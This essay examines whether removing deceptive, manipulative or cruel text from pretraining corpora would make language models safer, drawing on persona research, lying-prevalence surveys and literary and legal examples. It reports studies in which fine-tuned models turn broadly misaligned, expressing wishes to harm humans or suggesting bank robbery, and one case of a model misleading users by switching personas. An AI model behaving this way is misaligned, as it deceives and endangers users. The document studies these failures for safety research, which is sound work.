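# Removing deception, manipulation and cruelty from training text: what a corpus would have to lose

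## How a model learns conduct from text, and why dropping bad authors seems to help

Filtering means removing text from the training collection before a language model learns from it. Developers routinely filter out duplicates, garbled pages and toxic language. Some people concerned with AI safety would also remove text that shows people deceiving, manipulating or hurting one another, or drop the authors who behave that way, in the hope of making a model less likely to do the same. Whether this could work depends on how a model picks up conduct from text.

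### From corpus to assistant

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a very large collection of web pages, books, encyclopedia articles, forum threads and computer code. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model practices predicting the next word over and over. CSET's *The surprising power of next word prediction*, an explainer from a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a nursery rhyme. Given "Mary", the model assigns a probability to each word that might follow. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next word, "had", and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "had" becomes a little more probable. It then repeats the process with "Mary had". Nobody has to label the text, because the next word in the text is the correct answer. In practice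 the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and people measure the size of a corpus in tokens.

The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. CSET warns that its output mirrors the internet, "hate speech, dangerous information, and all". Developers turn it into an assistant in a later stage called post-training. They give it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

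The next word in a text depends not only on grammar but also on who is writing and what that person wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a small network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit came to track whether the reviewer liked the product, and it predicted good or bad ratings with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held that unit at its maximum or minimum, the network generated praise or complaints to match. The network had learned to represent the reviewer's attitude because it helps to predict what the reviewer will write next.

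To predict what a liar will say or do, a model also has to keep track of the liar's plans. In one story that Andreas had a model complete, Syd eats Lou's lunch out of the office freezer and then refills the lunchbox from the vending machine so that Lou won't notice. A sensible continuation has to reflect what Lou knows, what Syd knows, and what Syd wants Lou to believe. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar example in a 2023 conversation quoted in *Can LLMs Reason by Predicting the Next Word?* On the last page of a detective novel, the detective is about to name the murderer, and to predict that name a reader must have kept track of every character's intentions. A large corpus contains the words of honest people, bullies and swindlers, so a model has to learn to predict all of them to do well across the corpus.

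### The persona selection model

In February 2026 three researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude, named a view that had been circulating for some years. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) say that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge number of personas, such as real people, fictional characters and robots from films, and that post-training then picks out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares this character to Hamlet. People can sensibly discuss what Hamlet wants and believes although he does not exist, and they can discuss the Assistant the same way without attributing wants and beliefs to the underlying software.

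The more formal version borrows from probability theory. A base model carries a spread of guesses about what the Assistant might be like: helpful, perhaps, or rude, or manipulative. Each post-training example pairs an input *x* with a reply *y*, and serves as evidence. Guesses under which the Assistant would have given that reply gain weight, and guesses under which it would not have lose weight. In symbols:

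P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

The term P(persona) comes from the corpus. Filtering is an attempt to change it before post-training begins.

The persona account makes sense of some results that would otherwise look bizarre. Betley and colleagues trained models to slip security holes into code, and the models' output in conversations unrelated to code then included wishes to harm humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. On the persona account, someone who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious in other ways too, so the training made a malicious Assistant more plausible. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the broad effect went away. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play. One might object that the account fits too easily after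 the fact. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the training had left the models harmless, a supporter could have explained that as well.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-3, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. At each snapshot, the researchers had the model continue passages about a man called Alex, who meant to cause harm in some versions and was harmless in others. They averaged the model's internal activity over each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a "persona vector", and adding it back while the model writes pushes the output toward evil. They could extract a working vector after only 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early snapshots still pushed the finished assistant toward evil, so the trait predated post-training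 and survived it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) similarly reports that simple detectors could read emotion from base models as accurately as from post-trained ones.

Still, pretraining's effect on a model's persona may not show until later. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared an ordinary model with one whose pretraining was meant to instil chosen values from the first token. At the end of pretraining, the two scored 49.3% and 52.1% on a test of those values, a gap that could be chance. Most of the difference appeared only after post-training. Anyone who judges a filtered corpus by its base model could therefore miss a real effect.

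Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, that models always stay in character, or that post-training teaches nothing new. Their largest doubt is whether personas explain everything an assistant does, or whether training can also produce goals that belong to no character. In their example, a model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers trained it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would mislead the user even though neither character had lied. They also expect that much longer post-training could make assistants less persona-like, though they had not noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. If it does happen, the corpus will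 matter less than the discussion above suggests.

### Three kinds of conduct

Sorting training text for deception requires a definition of deception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, no definition of lying is universally accepted, and the dictionary's (a false statement made with the intention to deceive) has numerous problems. Deception is broader than lying, since people also deceive with silences, staged scenes and true but misleading remarks. Philosophers disagree about whether it includes keeping someone from learning a truth (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). For sorting training text, it seems better to include this, because much of what people worry about is an AI system that hides things. A working definition of deception is therefore deliberately giving someone a false belief, or deliberately hiding a truth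 so that a false belief survives.

Manipulation need not involve a false statement. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the philosopher Robert Noggle's account as the most influential. Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something in a way that the manipulator himself considers faulty. Everyday examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* include gaslighting (making a woman doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on someone else's) and emotional blackmail (threatening to sulk or end a friendship).

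The political theorist Judith Shklar's definition of cruelty, printed in Dissent, is the "wilful inflicting of physical pain on a weaker being" to cause anguish and fear. Much of the cruelty in writing is humiliation, so a definition for sorting text must also include psychological pain.

Deception, manipulation and cruelty all depend on what somebody intends, which makes the terms hard to apply to software. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) offers a way around this problem. A dialogue system can play a character who deceives, and behave much as a human deceiver would, without literally intending to deceive. The terms are also hard to apply to text, because a page can contain several people, and the one who means harm is often not the one who wrote it.

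### One lie, told five ways

Suppose a car dealer buys a car that spent two days under water and tells a buyer that it has never been in a flood. That lie can reach a corpus by several routes.

| How the text carries the lie | Example | Who is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Enacting it | The dealer's advertisement: "One owner, never been in a flood." | The author, to the reader |
| Urging or instructing | A post on a traders' forum: "Shampoo the carpets. If they ask, it's never been in a flood." | Nobody yet, but the author wants readers to |
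| Depicting it in fiction | A novel: "'Never been in a flood,' said Marsh, and patted the roof." | Marsh, who does not exist |
| Reporting it as fact | A news story: "The dealer told a retired nurse that the car had never been in a flood, the court heard." | A real person, but not the author |
| Analysing or warning | A consumer guide: "Sellers will say it has never been in a flood. Lift the carpet and look for silt." | Sellers, whom the author is trying to stop |

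Only the advertisement is an enactment, meaning text that is itself the harmful act. The novel, the news story and the consumer guide are depictions, which show or report the conduct without carrying it out or urging it. The same few words appear in every row, so a search for those words cannot separate them. Later classifiers try to improve on this by judging the whole passage. Useful detail is not a reliable sign of bad intent either. The consumer guide reveals about as much as the forum post, since anyone who knows where buyers look for silt knows where to clean. Real documents also mix the categories. For example, a warning about a scam may reprint the scam email in full.

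A result that Marks and colleagues recount suggests that plain description can be enough to teach a model conduct. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. This is a reason not to assume that depictions are harmless, but it is weaker evidence about a news story such as a report on a dishonest car dealer. The Pangolin statements were about an AI assistant and were repeated many times, whereas the news story gives a model little reason to conclude that the Assistant is dishonest. A depiction could teach a model how to play a liar without making the Assistant less honest.

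### The case for filtering

Many people reason, with some justification, that if a model imitates the people in its corpus, removing the worst people's writing should remove the worst behavior.

*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024), a final project for an AI alignment course posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes a procedure for removing unwanted behavior from training text. An existing language model scores each piece of text from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to show some unwanted behavior, such as deception or power-seeking. Pieces that score above a high threshold are removed. A model rewrites those that fall between a lower threshold and the high one, taking out the objectionable part and keeping the general meaning. The rest are left unchanged. Clarke estimated the cost at $187,500 for a corpus of 500 billion tokens at September 2024 prices, or about 4.3% of one estimate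 of GPT-3's training cost. Four-fifths of that is for output, assuming the model writes as many tokens as it reads, so scoring without rewriting would be far cheaper.

Clarke's reason for acting this early is that post-training leaves harmful abilities latent, and a user with a clever enough prompt can bring them back out. The persona vector results are consistent with this concern, since directions from early pretraining still steered the finished assistant. The formula above also gives a reason to act early, because if P(persona) is exactly zero for a malicious Assistant, no amount of post-training evidence can raise it.

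But a filter will almost never reduce a persona's starting odds to zero, and above zero the same formula is less encouraging. Suppose the odds of a malicious persona are 1 to 1,000, and one bad training example is ten times as likely under that persona as under the alternatives. After three such examples the odds are even. If filtering had cut the starting odds tenfold, to 1 to 10,000, it would take four examples instead of three. This is toy arithmetic, and Marks and colleagues think that a strict reading of training as probability updating goes beyond the evidence. But it suggests that removing a lot of text might add only modest protection if later training carelessly includes bad examples.

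Clarke acknowledges having trained no models, and suggests training two small ones from scratch, one on a curated corpus and one on the original, to compare them. Clarke also concedes that a model trained without deceptive text may become worse at detecting deception. Another problem is that the post moves between two aims, making a model unable to deceive and making it disinclined to, which could require removing different text.

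The word "show" also causes trouble. All five texts about the flooded car show deception, so a scorer that follows its instructions literally will flag all of them, including the consumer guide. Rewriting depictions causes problems too. If a model revises the novel so that Marsh tells the truth about the car, the plot may suffer, and if it revises the news story the same way, it adds a false account of a real trial to the corpus.

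### The honest novelist

Dropping whole authors looks simpler, since nobody has to judge each passage. The approach would suit a corpus like the one Andreas built for an experiment, an encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles, each by a single author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both. Andreas trained a small network on the articles without labeling their authors. Halfway through an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the author's type 98% of the time, and each article the network produced tended to follow one author's beliefs. If the B-type authors are the bad ones, dropping them leaves the network no purely B-type author to imitate.

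In that encyclopedia, the articles state exactly what their authors believe. Suppose the corpus also includes a novel by an honest woman who has never harmed anyone. Its narrator poisons his business partner, comforts the widow and lies convincingly to the police for two hundred pages. Screening authors for bad character would leave the book in. But to predict the narrator's next sentence, a model has to learn how the narrator thinks, and the novelist's honesty doesn't help it do that. Under the persona selection model, the personas learned in pretraining include fictional characters as well as their implied authors.

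An author's record is a poor guide to what is in the text, even if the novel does little damage. A defender of filtering can argue, and may well be right, that the novel's frame teaches the model that this is a story, perhaps because the narrator gets caught, much as the child in the school play learns acting. The record also fails in the other direction, since filtering by it would remove a convicted fraudster's book about growing tomatoes, which contains no deception.

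### Separability

How much a filter can achieve depends on how the harmful conduct is distributed over the corpus. Separability is the extent to which dropping a small share of the corpus removes a large share of that conduct. To measure it, we divide the corpus into units, which may be sources, authors, documents, passages or tokens, and record each unit's length in tokens and how much of the conduct it contains. We then remove the units in order of conduct per token, starting with the highest. S(x) is the share of the conduct removed when a share *x* of the tokens has been removed. The curve runs from S(0) = 0 to S(1) = 1. Removing units at random would give, on average, the straight line S(x) = x.

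Andreas's encyclopedia allows an exact calculation if the A and B statements are equally numerous and do not overlap. B-type authors write a third of the articles, and these contain two-thirds of all B statements, so S(1/3) = 2/3. The remaining B statements are in articles by O-type authors. Dropping those articles too would bring the total removed to two-thirds of the encyclopedia, including a third of the A statements, which nobody objected to. If the unit were a single statement, dropping half the text would remove every B statement and no A statements. Smaller units can only raise the curve, but removing single statements can damage the work they come from, as when a murder mystery loses the murderer's lines.

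Two invented corpora show how far the curves can differ:

| Share of tokens removed | Conduct gone, harm concentrated | Conduct gone, harm spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 2% |
| 5% | 90% | 8% |
| 20% | 96% | 30% |
| 50% | 99% | 65% |

In the concentrated corpus, most of the harmful conduct might come from a few scam archives and hate forums. The curve rises steeply and then nearly flattens, so a developer could stop at 5% and have removed most of the harm. In the spread-out corpus, almost every text contains a little of the conduct, and the curve stays close to the straight line. There is no good place to stop, because each further cut removes almost as large a share of the corpus as of the harmful conduct.

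One corpus can yield both curves, because the harm may look concentrated if the count includes only enactments and spread out if it also includes the novels, trial reports and consumer guides. Both curves are best cases, since they assume every unit is ranked correctly, and a real classifier will do worse.

S(x) measures text rather than behavior. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the evil persona forms so early because the trait is "shallow and ubiquitous online", although they did not trace it to particular documents. If they are right, and the relevant text was spread evenly through OLMo-3's training, a filter that removed 99% of it would still leave more than four times as much as the model had read when a working vector for the persona first appeared. The model might learn the trait more slowly from sparser text, and being able to represent an evil character does not make a model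 inclined to act like one. But even a filter this good, which is far better than anyone should expect, could leave enough text for the model to learn the character.

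## Ordinary kinds of writing that describe or teach harmful conduct

A great deal of text about lying, manipulation and cruelty comes from people doing respectable work. Novelists, historians, reporters, judges, negotiation teachers and security agencies all describe such conduct, often in enough detail that a reader could learn how to do it. Their different reasons for describing it affect how much a developer could remove and still have something worth keeping.

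### Novels

*Les Liaisons dangereuses*, Pierre Choderlos de Laclos's 1782 novel, consists almost entirely of letters. Two aristocrats, the Marquise de Merteuil and the Vicomte de Valmont, write to each other about the people they are seducing and ruining. Valmont's main target, a pious married woman named Madame de Tourvel, has sent a servant to follow him. When he finds out, he lets the servant watch him pay a poor family's tax debt just as officials are about to seize the family's belongings, then boasts of the trick to Merteuil. In the next letter, Tourvel describes the scene to a friend as evidence of his good heart. The two letters give the reader the plan, the motive and the effect on the victim. Elsewhere Merteuil recalls how she taught herself as a girl to hide her feelings, even hurting herself while she practiced looking pleased.

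All of this is depiction, since the characters are fictional. But the manipulators write in the first person without a narrator to interrupt them, so many pages look like enactment. One of Valmont's letters to Tourvel, read alone, is an ardent declaration of love. In the letter before it, he admits that he wrote it in bed with a courtesan, using her as a writing desk. A filter that judged each letter separately might well remove the confession and keep the deceptive love letter.

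Plots need conflict, and a lie is an easy way to create it because it gives two characters different beliefs about the same events. Some stories find conflict elsewhere, such as in a man's struggle against the sea, but *Les Liaisons dangereuses* depends on Merteuil and Valmont's schemes. Without them, little would remain except polite letters about music lessons and the opera.

Developers of fiction-writing models have run into the same need. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model for Pageshift Entertainment on about 6,000 public-domain books. They started from a base model because post-training pushes an assistant to be honest and direct, whereas a fiction model must be able to write unreliable narrators and characters who lie, manipulate or conceal things. Their model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality,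 but the three models differ in many other ways, so it is unclear how much the choice of a base model contributed.

Assistants seem to have trouble portraying villains. *The Storyteller in the Model* (Rigby, Saremi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yi and colleagues had models play characters at four moral levels, from virtuous to villainous. The models did worse as the characters became less moral, and tended to replace deceit with crude aggression or obvious moralizing. Yi and colleagues mainly blame safety training. A developer who wants to sell a tool to novelists therefore has a commercial reason to want a model that can write a convincing manipulator like Valmont.

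Rigby and colleagues also argue that storytelling habits such as conflict and resolution appear throughout blogs, journalism and academic papers. This seems right, but they are reviewing other people's studies, and their argument concerns conflict in general. A blog post about a broken boiler, for example, can have a struggle and a resolution without anyone lying.

### History, journalism and the courts

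Historians, reporters and judges have less choice than novelists, because part of their job is to record wrongs that people really committed.

In the fifth book of his *History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides tells how Athens sent a force to the small island of Melos in 416 BC. Before attacking, the Athenian envoys tell the island's leaders that they can pay tribute or be destroyed. The envoys decline to discuss justice, which they say matters only between parties of equal power. When the Melians put their hope in the gods and in Sparta, the envoys explain why neither will save them. The Melians refuse to submit, and Athens defeats them. Thucydides reports in about a sentence, without comment, that the Athenians killed the grown men they captured and sold the women and children into slavery.

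In Thucydides' Melian Dialogue, the Athenians make many threats but tell no obvious lies, so a filter for deception would probably pass it. A filter for cruelty might catch only the sentence about the killings and miss the cold argument before it that explains them. Thucydides presents the exchange as fact, but he partly composed it himself. He says early in the work that he gave his speakers the words each occasion seemed to require, while staying as close as he could to the general sense of what they said. If he had left out the threats and the massacre, readers would not know how an independent island came to be occupied by Athenian settlers.

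Reporters usually need more detail than Thucydides gave, because they write about living people who may deny everything and sue. In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in the Wall Street Journal on Theranos, a company that claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. According to a former senior employee, the company's own device routinely handled only 15 of the more than 240 tests it offered at the end of 2014. Conventional machines from other manufacturers did much of the rest. Theranos disputed the article, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Carreyrou had to set out what the company told the public, what happened in its laboratory and why outsiders had not noticed the difference, because readers could not have weighed the accusation without those details.

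A judge often has to go further, because the claimant must prove each element of fraud. In the English case *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a company's directors asked the public to lend it money, saying they would use it to improve the buildings, buy horses and vans, and expand the business. They really wanted it to pay off pressing debts. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether a statement about one's plans can be a false statement of fact, whether the directors had made it dishonestly, and whether it had influenced the lender, who had also made his own mistake about the security he would receive. The court decided in the lender's favor, and Lord Justice Bowen wrote that a man's state of mind is as much a fact as "the state of his digestion".

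The judgment reports the deception and analyzes it, probably more thoroughly than the directors did. Courts need that detail because later judges must decide whether a new case resembles the old one. A summary that said only that the directors had behaved dishonestly would be useless for this.

### Negotiation guides and security warnings

*Getting to Yes*, the 1981 negotiation guide by Roger Fisher and William Ury, includes a chapter on tricky tactics such as phony facts, threats and the good-guy/bad-guy routine. In another tactic, a negotiator lets the other side believe he has authority to settle. Once they have made their concessions, he says his boss must approve the deal, and uses the delay to ask for more. Fisher and Ury advise readers to recognize such a tactic, mention it openly and question whether it is a fair way to proceed.

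*Unethical Negotiation Tactics*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, teaches the same kind of lesson with a story about the producers Jon Peters and Peter Guber, who were negotiating with Sony. They had a real concern about timing, but they also raised two issues they did not care about. After arguing over all three through the night, they "conceded" the two phony issues and asked Sony to give way on timing. Sony gave them a month to negotiate with Warner. Like the consumer guide to flooded cars, the story would also show a reader how to carry out the deception. A vaguer version would be harder to abuse, but it would also make the tactic harder to recognize in a real negotiation.

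Some writing in this genre is closer to urging the conduct than warning against it. Albert Carr's 1968 Harvard Business Review essay, *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, defends bluffing as part of the job. An honest businessman who agrees with Carr has no reason to hide this advice, so it is openly available in libraries and course readers, alongside guides that teach people to resist bluffing.

Security agencies can give useful warnings with less detail. In 2023 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and several partners published *Phishing Guidance*, about messages that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software. It describes attackers who pose as managers, colleagues or IT staff, and recommends training and technical defenses. An employer can act on this without seeing a script for a convincing message. Of the six genres, this one would probably lose the least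 if a developer rewrote it to remove the passages most useful to attackers. But the agencies still have to describe the impersonation, because a warning to "beware of harmful emails" would be too vague to help.

### Bluffing and lying

Albert Carr compares business to poker, where a player who bluffs a friend out of a pot has done nothing wrong because bluffing is part of the game. In an extract printed in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, he remarks that nobody expects poker to follow "the ethical principles preached in churches". He holds that business also has its own ethics, separate from those of religion or private life, and applies this even to a job-seeker who lies about his age on a résumé.

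A lecture outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates Carr's claims about how business works from his conclusions about what is right. Carr claims that typical business practices break ordinary moral rules, that most people in business accept this, and that survival or success requires it. The outline notes that survival and success are very different. A company might need to bluff to become rich but not to stay open.

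Suppose a man who would accept $8,000 for his van says, "I can't go below $9,000." Carr's defenders can point out that an experienced buyer hears this as an opening position and would be foolish to rely on it. Similarly, under the American Bar Association's model rules for lawyers, a statement about what settlement a party would accept does not ordinarily count as a statement of material fact, because of the conventions of negotiation. The court in *Edgington* held the directors liable for misstating their intentions, but they were addressing people who had no reason to expect bluffing.

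That difference is also the main trouble with Carr's analogy. Poker players know the rules and can leave the table, but a customer, a patient or a new employee may not know that anyone is bluffing, and can hardly avoid buying things, needing care or earning a living. It seems better to judge a bluff by whether both sides knew the rules and freely chose to play. Critics can add that a bluff must sometimes fool someone to be worth trying, but this is also true in poker, so it cannot settle the matter alone. Fisher and Ury instead distinguish declining to disclose everything, which they do not consider deception, from deliberately misstating the facts or one's intentions, which they do. They would let the man keep quiet about the $8,000 but not lie about it.

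A filter would have trouble applying either test. The sentence about $9,000 is the same whether the buyer is a used-van dealer or a teenager, and it may even be true. The working definition of deception given earlier doesn't help either, because a bluff deliberately creates a false belief whether or not the other player has agreed to the game. Applying that definition strictly would flag poker manuals, sales guides and any football report in which a player sends a defender the wrong way with a dummy pass, but exempting all bluffing would keep Carr's essay, including the lie about the job-seeker's age.

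### Persuasion and manipulation

A similar dispute surrounds text that plays on emotion. A charity sends a letter with the name and photograph of one hungry child, because readers often give more readily to a child than to a statistic. The charity can say that hunger is terrible, that feeling sorry for the child is right, and that readers who are unmoved by a figure in the millions are mistaken. A critic can answer that the photograph discourages readers from asking how well the charity spends its money, or whether another charity could help more children.

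On Noggle's account of manipulation as trickery, whether a fundraising letter is manipulative depends on what the fundraiser thinks of the response he is trying to produce. Suppose two fundraisers send identical letters, one believing that the letter helps donors see the situation clearly and the other believing that it fools them. Only the second is manipulating anybody. Anyone who instead thinks that bypassing a reader's judgment is manipulative whatever the sender believes will condemn both letters or neither.

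A developer could filter for recognizable techniques, such as false deadlines, threats to withdraw affection, and attempts to cut someone off from friends, without inferring anyone's intentions. This would catch many clear cases, but it might also flag real deadlines, and it would miss Valmont's payment of a poor family's tax, which involves no technique on such a list. Advice about writing is just as hard to sort. Merteuil tells a fifteen-year-old girl, whom she is helping to corrupt, that a letter should say less about what the writer thinks than about what will please the reader, and a course on writing cover letters might offer much the same advice.

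### How often people lie

If most of the lying came from a few identifiable people, removing everything they wrote would avoid many of these judgments. Psychologists and communication researchers have collected much evidence on how lying is distributed among people.

DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996), in *Lying in Everyday Life*, asked 77 students and 70 people from the wider community to record, for a week, every social interaction of ten minutes or more and every lie they told in an interaction of any length. A lie was any intentional attempt to mislead someone, except saying "fine" when asked "How are you?" The students averaged 1.96 lies a day and the community members 0.97. Only one student and six community members told no lies that week.

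Most of these lies were mild, such as "Told her her muffins were the best ever." In about a quarter of their lies, the students faked a more positive feeling or opinion than they had, and in 3% they faked a more negative one. Less than 1% of the students' lies and 2.4% of the community members' were told to annoy or hurt someone. One person lied about a cost per square foot "to make money for the company". The researchers classified this as a lie for someone else's advantage, and Carr might not have counted it as wrong.

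An average of one or two lies a day could mean that everybody lies a little or that a few people lie a lot. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, put the question to 1,000 American adults in an online survey that also covered cat litter and water softeners. They dropped two respondents, one of whom had claimed 134 lies. The rest averaged 1.65 lies in the past 24 hours, but 59.9% reported none, and 5.3% told half of the total. Among those who had lied, the number of people who reported *x* lies was roughly

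152 × x^(−1.2)

so each doubling in the number of lies cut the number of people by a little more than half. In the terms of the separability curve, with people as the units instead of stretches of text, S(0.053) = 0.5. A filter could hardly ask for better.

Other surveys show the same general pattern. *A Few Prolific Liars* (Serota and Levine, 2014) reanalyzed a British survey that London's Science Museum had commissioned. *A few prolific liars in Japan* (Daiku, Serota and Levine, 2021) surveyed university students and cited similar results from Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. Serota and colleagues also surveyed American students and reanalyzed the 1996 student diaries.

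| Study | People | Period | Average lies a day | Share told by the most frequent liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DePaulo and colleagues, students | 77 | One week | 1.96 | 9% told 26% |
| Serota and colleagues, US adults | 998 | Past 24 hours | 1.65 | 5.3% told 50% |
| Serota and colleagues, US students | 225 | Past 24 hours | 2.34 | 5.8% told 22% |
| Serota and Levine, UK adults | 2,980 | An average day | 2.08 | 9.7% told about 43% |
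| Daiku and colleagues, Japanese students | 305 | Past 24 hours | 2.96 | 11.1% told 59% |

The British share follows from the group averages that Serota and Levine report. They set their cutoff for a prolific liar by removing the people with the highest counts until the variance of the remaining counts equaled the mean. The two would be equal if everyone lied at random at the same low rate, because the counts would then follow a Poisson distribution. This procedure removed everyone who told five or more lies a day. It gives a consistent cutoff, but it is weak evidence that prolific liars are a separate kind of person, because trimming the top off almost any lopsided distribution will eventually bring the variance down to the mean.

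Lies are unevenly distributed across people, but how unevenly depends on whom researchers ask and over what period. Someone who lies twice a week will have no lies to report in most one-day surveys. In the American student survey, 71.1% had lied in the past 24 hours and 92.4% in the past week. Extreme answers also affect the results. One of the 305 Japanese students reported 150 lies in a day, about a sixth of the group's total. That answer dropped out when Daiku and colleagues kept only the students who were reasonably confident of their count, but 7.2% of those remaining still accounted for 47.2% of the lies.

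Levine, Serota and Tony Docan-Morgan addressed the limits of one-day surveys by having more than 630people record their lies every day for three months, according to UAB News (2021), the news service of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The participants told 116,366 lies. About three-quarters consistently told two or fewer a day, while 6% averaged more than six and the top 1% more than 15. Stable differences between people explained about 58% of the variation, and day-to-day changes in the same person explained the rest. So prolific liars exist, but a one-day survey will also count some people who just lied more than usual that day.

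All these figures depend on people telling the truth about lying, and checks against behavior give mixed results. Serota and Levine describe a Dutch experiment where participants rolled a die in private and could earn more by misreporting it. Those who had admitted to more lies also reported higher rolls, with a correlation of 0.39. Markowitz (2025), in *From vulnerability to duplicity*, gave 784 American students eight word puzzles, three of which had no solution, and counted how many of those three they claimed to have solved. This cheating had a correlation of only 0.15 with the number of big lies they reported telling, and almost none with the number of white lies. Self-reports seem good enough to show that lying is unevenly distributed, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whose writing to drop.

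### Who writes about lying

In the 1996 diaries, only about 1% of the students' interactions that involved lies were in writing, and less than half of 1% of the community members'. That was before email became common, but people may still be less inclined to lie in writing. Scientific American's *This Is How Often People Lie in a Day* describes a later survey of 205 people by Markowitz, in which people were least likely to lie by email. This may be because email leaves a record, or because it gives people time to think before they answer.

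These surveys miss people who lie in writing for a living. A single fraudster can send thousands of scam messages, none of which would appear as a conversation in an ordinary person's diary. Written enactments might therefore come from an even smaller share of people than spoken lies do. If so, dropping those authors' text would remove enactments efficiently.

Dropping the writing of ordinary people who lie often would be less attractive. Kashy and DePaulo (1996), in *Who Lies?*, found that participants who told more lies were more manipulative and more concerned with the impression they made, but also more sociable. Sociable people may also write more messages and forum posts. If so, a developer who dropped the 5% of people who lie most often could lose more than 5% of the text. Most of the lost text would have nothing to do with lying.

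Text *about* lying has a much wider range of authors. The diary participants recorded 1,535 lies, and described what each lie was and why they had told it unless they chose to write "rather not say". Their entries form a large collection of presumably honest text about deception, written both by frequent liars and by people who had lied once that week. DePaulo and colleagues then wrote about the same lies in a psychology journal, where they published some of the entries.

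People also write about lies that others told them. A woman who never lies can post at length about an ex-husband who lied to her. The lender in *Edgington* had to explain the directors' lie to a court. In the novel, Tourvel sincerely describes Valmont's staged charity because she doesn't know it is a trick. Screening out dishonest authors would leave all of this writing in the corpus, along with the honest novelist's book.

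In a group of 1,000 people who lied as the surveyed American adults did, the 53 most frequent liars would tell half of the lies. If all 1,000 wrote about lying equally often, a filter that removed everything those 53 wrote would remove only 5.3% of the writing about lies. The surveys didn't measure how much people wrote about lying, so the equal rate is an assumption. The filter would remove somewhat more of this writing if frequent liars write more confessions than other people, and even less if the people they deceive do most of the writing.

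## Checking whether such text is where a model's harmful behavior comes from

A developer who removed text about lying, manipulation and cruelty would lose a lot of honest writing, so it makes sense to check first whether text on these subjects makes models behave badly. Much of the evidence comes from models that researchers have made harmful on purpose. They compare a model before and after, look for what changed inside it, and then look for the kind of text associated with that change.

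### Emergent misalignment

The insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues remains the standard example of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment strictly. Fine-tuning must have caused the increase in harmful behavior, both the question and the harmful content must lie outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and the model must not simply have become less capable. A model that learns to give bad medical advice doesn't meet this definition just by giving more of it.

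Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plainer account of the same work, gives the example of a user who needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. Ordinary GPT-4o's list starts with freelance work, while the list from a version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance starts with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

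Advice about car maintenance doesn't teach a model to rob banks, so the model must have picked up the idea earlier, most likely in pretraining. Emergent misalignment is therefore a useful place to look for the influence of the corpus.

### How researchers look inside a model

As a model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the whole list as a sum of a few more recognizable parts, called features:

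activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction for one feature, and each *a* measures how active that feature is on the current token. Training makes the sum match the original list as closely as possible while forcing almost all of the *a*'s to be zero. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features and could use 64 of them for any one token. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. To learn what a feature stands for, they read the passages on which it is most active.

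Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the base model under GPT-4o, because they expected the important features to have formed in pretraining. They then worked in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or code, and calculated how much each feature's average activity had risen.
2. They took the 1,000 features with notable rises and strengthened each one in ordinary GPT-4o, by adding a multiple of its direction *d* to the activations.
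3. They kept the ten that produced the most harmful answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and checked that weakening these features improved the misaligned models.
4. They read the web passages and chat logs on which the ten were most active.

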